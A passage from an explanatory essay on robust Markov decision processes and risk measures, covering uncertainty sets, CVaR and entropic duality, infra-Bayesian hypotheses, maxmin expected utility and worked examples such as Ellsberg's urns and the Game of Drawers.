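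An adversary that can keep changing the model also leaves the agent nothing to learn. If the dollar can move between rounds, the agent can do no better than pick at random, which is worth 5 dollars in total with γ = 0.9. If the dollar always stays behind the same door, the agent can open one door, see whether the dollar is there, and choose correctly from then on, which is worth 9.5 dollars even in the worst case. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) find more generally that when the robust Bellman equation fails, it tends to be because the agent could have learned something about the adversary. A robust plan that treats every step as a fresh worst case is therefore a poor guide to how well the agent would do if it could learn.

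### How large the set should be

The radius can come from data, known variation or guesswork. With data, the designer usually builds the set from a confidence interval. Suppose 60 per cent of n coin tosses have landed heads. A rough 95 per cent interval for the chance of heads is 0.6 ± 1.96 · √(0.24/n), which runs from 0.30 to 0.90 after 10 tosses and from 0.57 to 0.63 after 1,000. An agent that plans for the lower end refuses an even-money bet on heads at first, but accepts it after about 93 tosses if the share of heads stays at 60 per cent. The interval's width is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

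Grand-Clément notes that with a set built this way, the policy achieves at least its worst-case return over the set with at least the probability that the set contains the true model. This is because the true return can't be lower than this worst case when the true model is in the set.

The guarantee requires more caution in large problems. If the agent estimates 100 separate probabilities and wants to be 95 per cent sure that all the intervals are right, a standard correction makes each one a 99.95 per cent interval, which extends about 3.48 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. A rectangular adversary then sets all 100 probabilities to the worst ends of their intervals at once, a combination that would almost never occur if the estimation errors were independent.

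When conditions are known to vary, more data shrinks the set of models the agent plans for only until the set matches the real variation. Suppose a pesticide works 90 per cent of the time in dry years and 70 per cent in wet ones, and the farmer must decide before knowing the weather. More records will make those two estimates more precise but won't remove the difference between them.

Guesswork is hardest to avoid when an agent trains in a simulator, because more simulated runs don't show how far the simulator differs from the real world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, criticise most work on reinforcement learning in robust MDPs for assuming that the true probabilities lie within a ball around those of the training environment. That assumption requires an accurate simulator, and they want agents that can learn directly from the world.

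If the set is too small, the true expected return may be lower than the worst case the agent planned for. The farmer who allowed for a 0.1 chance of ruined soil expected heavy spraying to be worth at least 15.4. If the true chance is 0.2, all of it taken from the chance of a clean field, heavy spraying is worth only 13.6.

If the set is too large, the agent plans for models that nobody believes. With a total-variation radius of 1, the adversary can ruin the soil after any treatment, so the future no longer affects the farmer's decision. The farmer sprays lightly because that earns 3 this season, while heavy spraying earns 1.

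### What "overly conservative" means

Wang and colleagues warn that an adversary with too much power leads to impractical and overly cautious policies. This common complaint about robust methods normally means that the robust policy earns a lower return than the ordinary one when the nominal model is right. The ordinary policy is by definition the best one for that model, so the complaint applies to any robust policy that gives up some nominal return. Whether a policy gives up too much depends on the plausibility of the other models it guards against.

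Accepting a lower expected return under the nominal model does not always reduce the variance. The farmer who knew little about heavy spraying switched to light spraying, which lowered the expected return under the nominal model from 17.2 to 16.5. The standard deviation rose from 3.6 to 4.5, because heavy spraying produces a clean field 80 per cent of the time and light spraying only half the time. Both figures count against the switch if the nominal model is right, but the farmer switched because of doubt about that model, so neither figure can show whether the switch was sensible.

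One reply to the complaint is to use sets that aren't rectangular, so that states can share errors. A factor model, for example, builds every transition from a small number of underlying distributions, and changing one of them affects every state that uses it. Grand-Clément shows that planning with such sets is tractable when rewards don't depend on the next state. But in that case the sets lead to the same worst-case values and the same plan as an sa-rectangular set, because whatever makes an underlying distribution bad for one state makes it bad for all of them.

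Another proposal, "lightning does not strike twice", limits the adversary to a fixed number of departures from the nominal model in each run. The agent plans with a count of the departures so far, which keeps the problem tractable. Grand-Clément points out that a real agent sees only the outcome and usually can't tell whether an unlucky result came from a changed probability or from ordinary chance.

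Other replies keep the set but change how the agent uses it. Suppose light spraying is known to work half the time, while heavy spraying might work 60 or 90 per cent of the time. This example leaves out ruined soil and treats the two possibilities as equally likely when averaging.

| | Value if heavy works 60% | Value if heavy works 90% | Worst value | Average value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
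| Light spraying | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| Heavy spraying | 15.4 | 18.1 | 15.4 | 16.75 | 1.1 |

Regret is the difference between an action's value and the best action's value under the same model. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret across the models is smallest. It chooses heavy spraying, as does averaging over the models, while worst-model planning chooses light spraying. Minimax regret is useful when some models are bad whatever the agent does, because lowering every action's value equally doesn't change regret. It still doesn't account for how likely each model is, and it is harder to compute over many steps because regret depends on what the best policy for each model would have done from the start.

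Averaging over the possible models uses their likelihoods, but it needs a prior, and a disastrous model with a weight of one per cent has little effect on the result. Finding the best policy on average is also intractable in general, even with only two models, when one model is drawn at the start and kept. If a new model is drawn at every step, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP that uses the average probabilities.

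Bayesian sets combine the two approaches. The agent starts with a prior over models, updates it on the data, and plans for the worst model in a set that holds, say, 95 per cent of the updated probability. After six heads in ten tosses, an agent whose prior treated every bias as equally likely is 95 per cent sure that the coin lands heads at least 35 per cent of the time. A bet on heads is worst when the chance of heads is lowest, so the agent can plan for 0.35, which is less pessimistic than the 0.30 from the confidence interval. If its prior were equivalent to having already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, it would plan for about 0.43. A Bayesian set can therefore be tighter than a confidence interval, but how far it can be trusted depends on the prior.

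### When no hypothesis is the whole truth

All these methods still assume that the set contains the true model, or one close to it. An agent in the real world can't count on this, because the world is far more complicated than any model the agent could store. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, addresses the problem by letting each hypothesis be incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, which can be precise about some things and leave others open. The agent judges an action by its lowest expected reward within the set.

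Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Ordinary probabilities describe fairly well the robot's movements and the objects it handles. People are harder to predict, and what they do may depend on how the robot has treated them before. A hypothesis can describe the objects exactly but give only a range for what people will do.

The swapped coin from earlier shows the advantage. Suppose someone changes the coin before every toss, perhaps after studying the agent's past bets, but always picks one that lands heads between 55 and 65 per cent of the time. A Bayesian agent that considers only coins of fixed bias may have no true hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn and act on the true hypothesis that the chance of heads is always between 55 and 65 per cent.

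This goes beyond a standard robust MDP, in which the designer supplies a single set. Appel and Kosoy's agent starts with many candidate sets and has to learn which ones hold. They measure its performance by comparing its rewards over T rounds with the best guarantee that a true hypothesis M offers:

regret = T · max over a of f_M(a) − E[total reward]

Here f_M(a) is the lowest expected reward of action a under M, and regret is measured in the worst environment that fits M. If a correct call of heads earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the coin hypothesis guarantees an expected reward of 0.55 per toss, so the benchmark for 10,000 tosses is 5,500. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and if the agent's list also includes "at least 0.62" and that is true too, the benchmark rises to 6,200. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis therefore doesn't stay pessimistic in a favorable environment,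 as long as one of its hypotheses captures what makes the environment favorable.

The benchmark is deliberately weak. Earlier researchers had found robust MDPs in which regret against a stronger benchmark, the best policy in hindsight, grows exponentially with episode length.

Appel and Kosoy prove their main bounds for an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the environment and chooses actions that either earn close to the benchmark or help distinguish between the hypotheses. The estimator is modeled on a prediction market. For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, regret grows no faster than H · √(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was H² · (SAT²)^(1/3). A hundredfold increase in T multiplies the new bound by 10 and the old one by about 22. Under both bounds, the average regret per episode falls towards zero as T grows.

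But the new bound grows faster with the number of states. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with 100 states, 10 actions and 10-step episodes, it becomes smaller than the earlier bound only after about a billion episodes. In a second setting, robust linear bandits, the agent makes one-step choices under hypotheses with a linear structure. The new bound for this setting grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class, while the earlier one grew with its square.

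These results concern how much experience an agent needs but don't address computing time. The algorithm is not efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast one could achieve the same growth in T. Aryal has since run experiments with small infra-Bayesian agents. The guarantee also depends on the list of hypotheses, at least one of which has to be true. An incomplete hypothesis is easier to get right than a complete one, but a hypothesis that leaves almost everything open guarantees almost nothing, even though it is nearly always true.

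## When risk aversion and robustness are the same calculation

A ticket pays 10 dollars with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 6 dollars on average. One agent trusts those odds but scores gambles by CVaR with α = 2/3, which averages the worst two-thirds of cases. These are the 40 per cent that pay nothing and another 26.7 per cent that pay 10 dollars, so the score is 0.267 × 10 / 0.667 = 4 dollars. A second agent is risk-neutral but thinks the chance of winning could be as low as 0.4. It plans for the worst model and values the ticket at 0.4 × 10 = 4 dollars.

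A large family of risk measures, including CVaR, can be rewritten as the worst expected value over a set of probability distributions. An agent that dislikes risk may therefore be doing the same calculation as one that doubts its model.

### Coherent scores as worst cases

The result applies to scores that are "coherent", which means that they meet four conditions. The literature usually states them for losses. For payoffs, where higher is better, they are:

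- If one gamble pays at least as much as another in every case, it scores at least as high. The average minus a variance penalty fails this test, as the free ticket showed earlier.
- Adding a sure sum to every payoff raises the score by that sum. The certainty equivalent under square-root utility fails, since it varies with wealth.
- Doubling every payoff doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor. Entropic risk fails.
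- Two gambles held together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores. The 5 per cent quantile fails. A bond that pays 100 but defaults 4 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent quantile of 100. Two independent bonds of this kind have a 7.8 per cent chance of at least one default, so their joint quantile is also 100, when it should be at least 200.

Ang, Sun and Yao (2015), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, give the classical theorem. A score is coherent if and only if there is a closed, convex set 𝒫 of probability distributions such that

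score[X] = min over p in 𝒫 of E_p[X]

This is the dual representation. The theorem also needs a continuity condition, which always holds when there are finitely many outcomes. No distribution in 𝒫 may give positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal distribution.

A worst expected value is coherent because each expected value meets all four conditions and taking the minimum preserves them. For example, when the agent scores two gambles together, it has to use the same worst-case distribution for both. When it scores them separately, each gamble can have its own worst distribution, so the separate scores can't add up to more than the joint score.

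The converse can be proved geometrically. With n possible outcomes, a gamble is a list of n payoffs, and the score forms a surface above the space of such lists. The conditions on scaling and on holding gambles together make this surface concave, like a dome. For any gamble X, a flat sheet can therefore touch the surface at X and lie on or above it everywhere else. The scaling condition makes the sheet pass through the origin, so its height at a gamble is a weighted sum of the payoffs, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

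These weights are probabilities. No weight can be negative, because a gamble that never loses money scores at least zero and the sheet is at least as high as the score. The weights must also add up to 1, because a sure gain of one dollar scores 1, a sure loss of one dollar scores −1, and the sheet must lie on or above both points. The expected payoff under these probabilities equals the score at X and is never below the score at any other gamble. Repeating this for every gamble produces the distributions that make up 𝒫.

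For CVaR, the set has a simple form. Ang and colleagues prove that, if q is the nominal distribution, it contains every p that satisfies p ≤ q/α for every outcome. The adversary can multiply any probability by at most 1/α, provided that the total remains 1. The CVaR formula given earlier explains why. For any such p and any number z,

E_p[X] ≥ z − E_p[max(z − X, 0)] ≥ z − E_q[max(z − X, 0)] / α

and the largest value of the right-hand side is the CVaR. No distribution in the set can therefore give a lower expected payoff than the CVaR, and the adversary reaches exactly that figure by raising the probabilities of the worst outcomes as far as the limit allows. With α = 2/3 the limit is a factor of 1.5, so the ticket's chance of losing can rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

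The set also contains more favourable models, since the same limit lets the chance of winning rise to 0.9. This matters if the agent can buy an opposite ticket, which pays 10 dollars when the original one loses. The opposite ticket's CVaR is 1 dollar, its expected payoff when the original ticket wins 90 per cent of the time. An agent that believes the chance of winning lies between 0.4 and 0.6 values both tickets at 4 dollars, so two agents can agree on the original ticket and still have different objectives.

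When α is small, CVaR ignores the best outcomes. The wide gamble from earlier pays 0, 50 or 100 dollars with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 25, which is the expected payoff under the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) avoids this by averaging CVaRs at several levels. Giving equal weight to the plain average and to CVaR at α = 0.2 yields a score of 37.5, which is the expected payoff under the probabilities 0.3, 0.65 and 0.05. Such mixtures, known as spectral risk measures, are also coherent.

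### The entropic case

Entropic risk isn't coherent, but it belongs to a larger class called convex risk measures, which drop the scaling condition. In their dual form, the adversary may choose any distribution but has to pay for departing from the nominal one. For entropic risk the price is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

ERM_β[X] = min over p of ( E_p[X] + KL(p, q) / β )

*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) states the penalty in this form. Osogami writes it as β times the divergence, which can't be right, because a more risk-averse agent would then face a more restrained adversary.

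The adversary's best choice is to multiply each outcome's probability by e^(−βx), where x is the payoff, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.0811 per dollar, the ticket gives these figures:

| Chance of winning | Expected payoff | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2.27 | 5.27 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4.13 | 6.13 |

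The lowest total is 5 dollars, at a chance of 0.4, and the entropic formula from earlier also gives exactly 5. If the divergence were instead subject to a fixed limit of 0.0811, the adversary would again choose 0.4, but the ticket would be worth 4 dollars because no penalty would be added.

The two versions respond differently to higher stakes. If the prize doubles to 20 dollars, the adversary with a fixed limit keeps the chance of winning at 0.4, and the value doubles to 8 dollars. The adversary that is penalized for distorting the odds now has more to gain from doing so, so it lowers the chance of winning to 0.23, and the total is 8.10 dollars instead of 10. This is reasonable for an agent that dislikes large risks, but odd as an account of doubt about the model, because raising the prize gives no new information about the odds.

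### From one gamble to a sequence of decisions

With any score in place of CVaR, the nested Bellman equation from earlier is

v(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + γ · score[v(s′)] )

If the score is coherent, the dual representation turns this into

v(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) )

which is the robust Bellman equation. For CVaR, 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that multiplies no nominal probability by more than 1/α. The adversary chooses from each of these sets independently, so the collection of models is sa-rectangular. Because the equations are identical, the values and the best actions are too.

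Osogami proved this for problems with a finite number of steps, first for nested CVaR and then for nested spectral measures. He calls two problems equivalent if they have the same optimal action in every state for any parameter values. The simplest version of his theorem requires the state and action to determine the immediate cost. If the cost is random, the agent must also apply the risk measure to it separately, and in the robust version the adversary can also distort the cost distribution.

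*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) extends the result to infinite horizons, infinitely many states and unbounded costs. The extension requires a coherent risk measure with a mild continuity property, limits on how fast costs can grow, and random disturbances that are independent from one step to the next. In a finite MDP with discounting, the continuity and growth conditions hold automatically, but independence has to be built into the model. For example, if a wet year makes the next year more likely to be wet, the state has to include the weather.

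For a fixed policy, the worst expected total cost is itself a coherent risk measure of the total cost. A nested agent is therefore minimising a risk measure of the whole run, but not a standard one, and the set of probability distributions that defines the measure generally depends on the policy.

For convex risk measures, Zhang and colleagues define a "soft" robust MDP, in which the adversary may choose any transition model but incurs a penalty at every step. If the penalty is the one in the risk measure's dual representation, every stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) has the same value in the soft robust MDP as in the risk-sensitive MDP, and the two share a deterministic optimal policy. The proof is for finite MDPs with discounting. A standard robust MDP is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the uncertainty set and infinite outside it.

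This result depends on how the risk-sensitive problem handles the agent's own random choices. Zhang and colleagues take a plain average over those choices and apply the risk measure only to chance in the environment. Under an older definition, the Markov risk measure, the matching uncertainty set generally depends on the policy, unlike in a standard robust MDP. The two definitions agree for policies that don't randomise. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, presents the theorems by Osogami, Bäuerle and Glauner, and Zhang's group as a single line of work. It attributes the growing use of risk measures partly to their computational efficiency.

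The saving is easy to see in the entropic case, where the minimum over models has an explicit solution:

v(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) − (γ/β) · ln Σ q(s′) e^(−βv(s′)) )

An agent can estimate the sum from recorded transitions, without searching over models. Zhang and colleagues use this to build an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset without estimating the transition model.

Without discounting, the entropic equivalence also holds for the return of the whole run. Osogami shows that minimising the expected exponential of the total cost gives the same policy as planning against an adversary that is penalised at each step by a Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence between two distributions over whole runs is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so penalising the adversary step by step is equivalent to penalising it once for the whole run.

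### One budget for the run, or a new one at every step

Static CVaR, which scores the return of the whole run, has its own worst-case form. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) show that it equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors that fit within a given "error budget". Under this budget, which comes from applying the CVaR set described above to whole runs, the adversary can multiply the probability of any run by at most 1/α.

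A run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so any budget the adversary uses early is unavailable later. In the earlier coin game, an agent with α = 0.5 planned to toss again after tails. The adversary has a budget of a factor of 2 and uses all of it to raise the chance of tails on the first toss from 0.5 to 1, so the second toss has to keep its true odds. This is why the agent's original plan treated the second toss in a risk-neutral way. To stick to such a plan, an agent must keep track of its risk level, which in effect records how much of the budget the adversary has left.

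The set for static CVaR is not rectangular, because what the adversary can do at one step depends on what it did before. The nested adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at every step. With α = 2/3, it can multiply the probability of a ten-step run by up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, while the static adversary can multiply it by at most 1.5.

Suppose an agent will hold ten of the tickets in a row and must pay a $10,000 penalty if all ten lose. The table shows the penalty and the winnings as separate problems, both with α = 2/3.

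| | Nominal model | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that all ten lose | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.60% |
| Expected penalty, in dollars | 1.05 | 1.57 | 60.47 |
| Value of the winnings, in dollars | 60 | 51.7 | 40 |

The nested agent would pay up to 60 dollars to insure against a penalty that costs about one dollar on average. If a single draw with the same overall probability decided whether the penalty applied, the same agent would pay at most 1.57 dollars. The difference comes from the same compounding as in the two-toss game, and with twenty steps the largest factor would be over 3,000.

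But nesting doesn't always lower the value. Suppose a task pays 100 dollars if ten steps all succeed, and each step fails 5 per cent of the time. The average payoff is 59.9 dollars. The nested adversary can raise each step's failure rate to 7.5 per cent, which reduces the average to 45.9 dollars. The static adversary can raise the overall chance of failure by half, from 40.1 to 60.2 per cent, which reduces it to 39.8 dollars. This is equivalent to a failure rate that climbs from 7.5 per cent on the first step to 10.6 per cent on the last. The static adversary can exceed the nested one's limit on later steps because it has already lowered the probability of the runs that are still succeeding, which leaves more of its budget for them.

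So there is no simple conversion between nested and static CVaR. A designer could set α to 0.96 at each step, so that ten steps together allow a factor of only 1.5. Every model available to the nested adversary would then also be available to the static one, so the nested score could never be lower than the static score. But the nested score could be much less cautious. The ten tickets would be worth 58.3 dollars under nested CVaR, against 51.7 under static CVaR.

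Whether the compounding is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. Ten tickets that each win 40 per cent of the time are about 58 times as likely to all lose as ten that each win 60 per cent of the time. If the worry is that the estimate is wrong in the same direction for every ticket, 40 dollars is the correct worst-case value for the ten. If the odds are known to be 60 per cent, that value is hard to defend, because the ten tickets pay less than 40 dollars only 5.5 per cent of the time and pay 50 dollars or more 83 per cent of the time.

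### How far the equivalence goes

The theorems show that matched objectives have the same optimal policy, so someone who watches an agent act on a fixed nominal model can't tell whether its designer started from a risk measure or from the corresponding uncertainty set. A risk-averse agent's score is also a guaranteed minimum for its expected return under every model in the matching set. For example, if the ticket's true chance of winning is 0.45, the CVaR agent's valuation of 4 dollars is still below the true average of 4.5 dollars.

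That guarantee covers only the models in the set, and nobody has fitted the set to evidence. With α = 2/3, the ticket's chance of winning ranges from 0.4 to 0.9, whether the nominal 0.6 comes from ten trials or from 100,000. The lower end of the rough 95 per cent interval used earlier reaches 0.4 after about 23 trials. With fewer trials, the CVaR set leaves out bad models that are still plausible, and with many more it includes models that the data have nearly ruled out.

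The set fits rare events especially badly. If the nominal model puts the chance of ruined soil at one in 1,000, the adversary can raise it to at most 1.5 in 1,000, but a farmer with a few dozen seasons on record could easily have that estimate wrong by a factor of ten. A smaller α allows larger factors, but it also makes the agent more pessimistic about common events whose probabilities it can estimate well.

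*Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems* (Shao, Gupta and Haskell, 2022) examines when a small error in the model leads to only a small change in a risk-averse agent's optimal value and policy. The dual representation does not settle this question, so the paper adds conditions, including continuity of the costs, the transition probabilities and the available actions. Under stronger conditions, it gives explicit bounds on the change in value. It also counts a mistaken estimate of the decision maker's attitude to risk as a modelling error.

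The theorem also doesn't imply that every robust agent dislikes spread in its payoffs. Ang and colleagues use a separate condition for risk aversion, which requires every gamble with an uncertain payoff to score worse than its average. A coherent score can fail this condition, because if the set of models contains only the nominal one, the score is coherent but equals the average payoff.

Suppose an agent can buy either of two tickets and estimates that each has a 0.6 chance of winning 10 dollars. From long experience, it puts the first ticket's chance between 0.58 and 0.62, but it has tried the second only a handful of times and puts that chance between 0.3 and 0.9. A worst-model planner values the first ticket at 5.80 dollars and the second at 3 dollars. CVaR and entropic risk give both tickets the same value, because they depend only on the nominal distribution of payoffs, which is identical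 for the two. The robust agent's score is still coherent, but it is lower for the second ticket because the agent is less sure of that ticket's odds, not because the payoffs vary more widely.

*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) gives conditions under which an uncertainty set corresponds to a spectral risk measure. The main condition is that if the set allows a certain distortion of one event's probability, it must allow the same distortion for any other event with the same nominal probability. The set must also contain one distortion that is more extreme than all the rest. Sets built from data usually break the main condition, because an agent has seen some transitions far more often than others.

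Risk aversion and robustness can differ even when the payoff has no spread. Suppose that, under the nominal model, a treatment is certain to leave the field clean, so the field will sell for 20. Every risk measure discussed here values the sale at exactly 20, because the payoff doesn't vary. A robust agent that allows for a 0.1 chance of ruined soil values it at 18.

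## When risk aversion and robustness recommend different actions

A robust agent can mark down a payoff that never varies, like the sale of the clean field, and it can also leave a wild gamble at its full average value. Yet people often argue that planning for the worst case must make an agent risk-averse:

1. An agent that plans for the worst case marks down any action that might turn out badly.
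2. A gamble might turn out badly.
3. So the agent marks down gambles.

The argument works for worst-outcome planning, which values a gamble at its lowest prize. It fails for worst-model planning because it uses "might turn out badly" in two senses. In the first line, the phrase has to mean that the action's expected return may be lower than the agent's estimate, but in the second it means that a single run may go badly. A coin flip that pays 100 dollars or nothing may well pay nothing, but if the coin is fair under every model in the uncertainty set, the expected return is always 50 dollars and the agent has no reason to value the flip at less than that.

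The argument can be repaired by adding the premise, which is often true, that gambles are the actions whose expected returns the agent knows least well. Suppose an agent has tried two actions 25 times each, and both have paid 50 dollars on average, one with a standard deviation of 50 dollars and the other with a standard deviation of 5. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 20 dollars either side of the first average and about 2 dollars either side of the second, so a worst-model planner prefers the steadier action, just as a risk-averse agent would. But after 2,500 trials of each, the margins shrink to about 2 dollars and 20 cents respectively, and the planner's preference almost disappears. The premise is also false when the gamble is familiar and the steady option is new.

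### A known coin against a doubtful promise

Suppose an agent must choose between a bet and an IOU. The bet pays 100 dollars or nothing on the flip of a coin that long testing has shown to be fair. The IOU is a new borrower's promise to pay 55 dollars. The borrower has always paid so far, so the 55 dollars are certain under the agent's nominal model. But the record is short, and the true chance that the borrower defaults and pays nothing could be as high as 3 in 11. At that chance, the IOU would be worth 40 dollars on average.

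The table gives the values for four agents. The risk-averse agents use the entropic score with β = 0.01, and the robust agents compute their scores at the worst-case default rate.

| Agent | Coin | IOU | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the model, risk-neutral | 50 | 55 | IOU |
| Trusts the model, risk-averse | 38.0 | 55 | IOU |
| Doubts the model, risk-neutral | 50 | 40 | Coin |
| Doubts the model, risk-averse | 38.0 | 36.8 | Coin |

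The robust, risk-neutral agent chooses a gamble with an even chance of paying nothing over an apparently safe 55 dollars. If the borrower turns out to be reliable, the agent has given up 5 dollars on average and accepted a much wider spread of outcomes, which would look reckless to an observer.

The risk-averse agent that trusts its model takes the IOU to avoid gambling on the coin. If the default rate is really 3 in 11, the IOU is the worse gamble, though the agent's model doesn't show this. The agent then earns 40 dollars on average when it could have had 50. It also does worse by its own standard, because with the correct odds it would value the IOU at 36.8 dollars and the coin at 38.

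The two attitudes can also favor different actions within one agent. If the agent in the last row becomes more risk-averse, with β = 0.02, it values the coin at 28.3 dollars and the IOU at 33.2, so it switches back to the IOU.

Risk aversion and robustness recommend the same action when the gamble is also the option with uncertain odds. If the choice is between 45 dollars in cash and a bet on a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the robust agent values the bet at 40 dollars and the risk-averse agent values it at 38, so both take the cash. Everyday gambles are often like this, which may be why the three-line argument sounds right.

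### Ellsberg's urns and the maxmin rule

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed an experiment in which doubt about the odds varies but the prizes stay the same. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, describe it with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person can bet on either colour from either urn, and a correct bet wins 100 dollars. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer betting on urn A.

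No single probability for red in urn B explains this. A person who thought red had less than an even chance there would think black had more than an even chance, and would prefer a bet on black from urn B to either bet on urn A. Risk aversion doesn't explain it either. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) shows that someone who treats the colours in urn B as equally likely has the same expected utility, ½u(100) + ½u(0), for all four bets, whatever the utility function u.

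Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the person knows too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a set C of them and judge each bet f by the lowest expected utility in the set:

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

This is the maxmin expected utility rule, which is worst-model planning applied to a single decision. If C allows anything from 40 to 60 red balls in urn B and utility is proportional to money, a bet on either colour from urn B is worth 40 dollars and a bet on urn A is worth 50. The person would choose urn A unless its prize fell below 80 dollars.

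The published version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper, from 1989, proves that a person's preferences follow this rule if and only if they satisfy certain axioms. Most of these are standard, such as the requirement that preferences be transitive. Two of them do the distinctive work:

- Uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two bets, a mixture of the two must be at least as good as either. In urn B, the person could toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back. The chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth 50 dollars although each bet alone is worth 40.
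- Certainty independence: mixing two bets with the same sure payoff, in the same proportions, must not change which one the person prefers. The usual independence axiom says this for a mixture with any third bet, and so leaves no room for hedging.

The rule separates a person's attitude to known odds, expressed by the curve of u, from their doubt, expressed by the set C. Someone with a straight-line u is neutral about risk but can still prefer urn A. But the theorem recovers C from a person's choices, so it doesn't show that C is a reasonable response to the evidence.

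### The Game of Drawers

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues against the rule in *Knightian uncertainty*, a blog post named after the economists' term for uncertainty without definite probabilities. In his main example, a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (average $3) | gain $2 |
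| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (average $5) | gain $10 |

The player is completely uncertain about the box but trusts the odds inside the drawers. In dollars, drawer A's worst average payoff is 3 and drawer B's is 2, so a player following the maxmin rule picks drawer A and loses 1,000 dollars 99 per cent of the time. Soares expects most people to pick drawer B.

Soares objects that the rule assumes the worst case for one kind of uncertainty and averages over the rest, and he considers the line between the two arbitrary. He thinks caution belongs in the utilities. Suppose he can take either a sure 100 dollars or a roll of a thousand-sided die, which loses him 898 dollars if it lands on 1 and otherwise pays 101. The die pays slightly more on average (a tenth of a cent, not the dollar that Soares states), but he takes the sure money because the small chance of losing 898 dollars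 matters more to him than the likely gain of one extra dollar. If the figures were utilities, which already account for how bad the loss would be for him, he would take the die.

The same move can be used to defend the maxmin rule, because that rule is also applied to a utility function. With the entropic utility used above and β = 0.01, drawer A is about as bad as a certain loss of 999 dollars in either box, and the maxmin player opens drawer B. If the payoffs are already utilities, the 99 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is no objection by Soares's own standard, since an ordinary expected-utility player who knew it was facing Box 1 would also open drawer A. The game is therefore a good demonstration that robustness doesn't supply risk aversion, but the player accepts the 99 per cent chance of loss because of its utility function rather than the maxmin rule.

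The rule's fault, if it has one, is that it gives up 5 dollars of average return in Box 2 to gain 1 dollar in Box 1. A player with a single probability for Box 1 would make that trade only if the probability were above five in six. A defender can answer that players rarely know so little that the set must include probabilities near one for Box 1. If the set contains only probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, drawer A's worst average is 3.60 dollars and drawer B's is 4.40, so the maxmin player opens drawer B.

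Another response is to keep the doubt but replace maximin with a different decision rule. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, compare maximin with minimax regret and with averaging over a prior. In the Game of Drawers, minimax regret recommends drawer B, whose largest regret is 1 dollar, compared with 5 dollars for drawer A. Averaging over an even prior on the boxes also recommends drawer B, which averages 6 dollars, compared with 4 dollars for drawer A.

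Soares also thinks the rule handles ignorance badly. Suppose a tennis match is over, and the agent has a complicated logical sentence that is true only if Anabel won, but hasn't worked out whether it is true. If the agent's set of probabilities that she won includes both 0 and 1, it refuses to bet on either competitor, even at odds of a billion to one in its favour. The hedging axiom partly answers this objection, because the agent can toss a coin to decide whom to back and so get an even chance of winning. But the agent has to commit to the result of the toss, because if it reconsiders after the coin has landed, it will be judging a bet on one competitor and will refuse again.

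Doubt can make an agent refuse a very good bet, but it can also make an agent bolder. In the gambler's problem, the robust gambler stakes as much as is useful on each toss because the coin may be unfavourable.

### What more data changes

Soares says that a maxmin agent plays defensively forever, no matter how favorable its environment turns out to be. That holds only if the set of models the agent considers never shrinks as it gathers data.

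After nine or ten payments on the IOU without a default, a default rate of up to roughly 3 in 11 is still possible at 95 per cent confidence. After 32 such payments, the highest plausible rate falls to 8.9 per cent, so the IOU is worth at least 50.1 dollars on average. The robust, risk-neutral agent then takes it over the coin. The risk-averse agent would still value the coin at 38 dollars after a million tosses.

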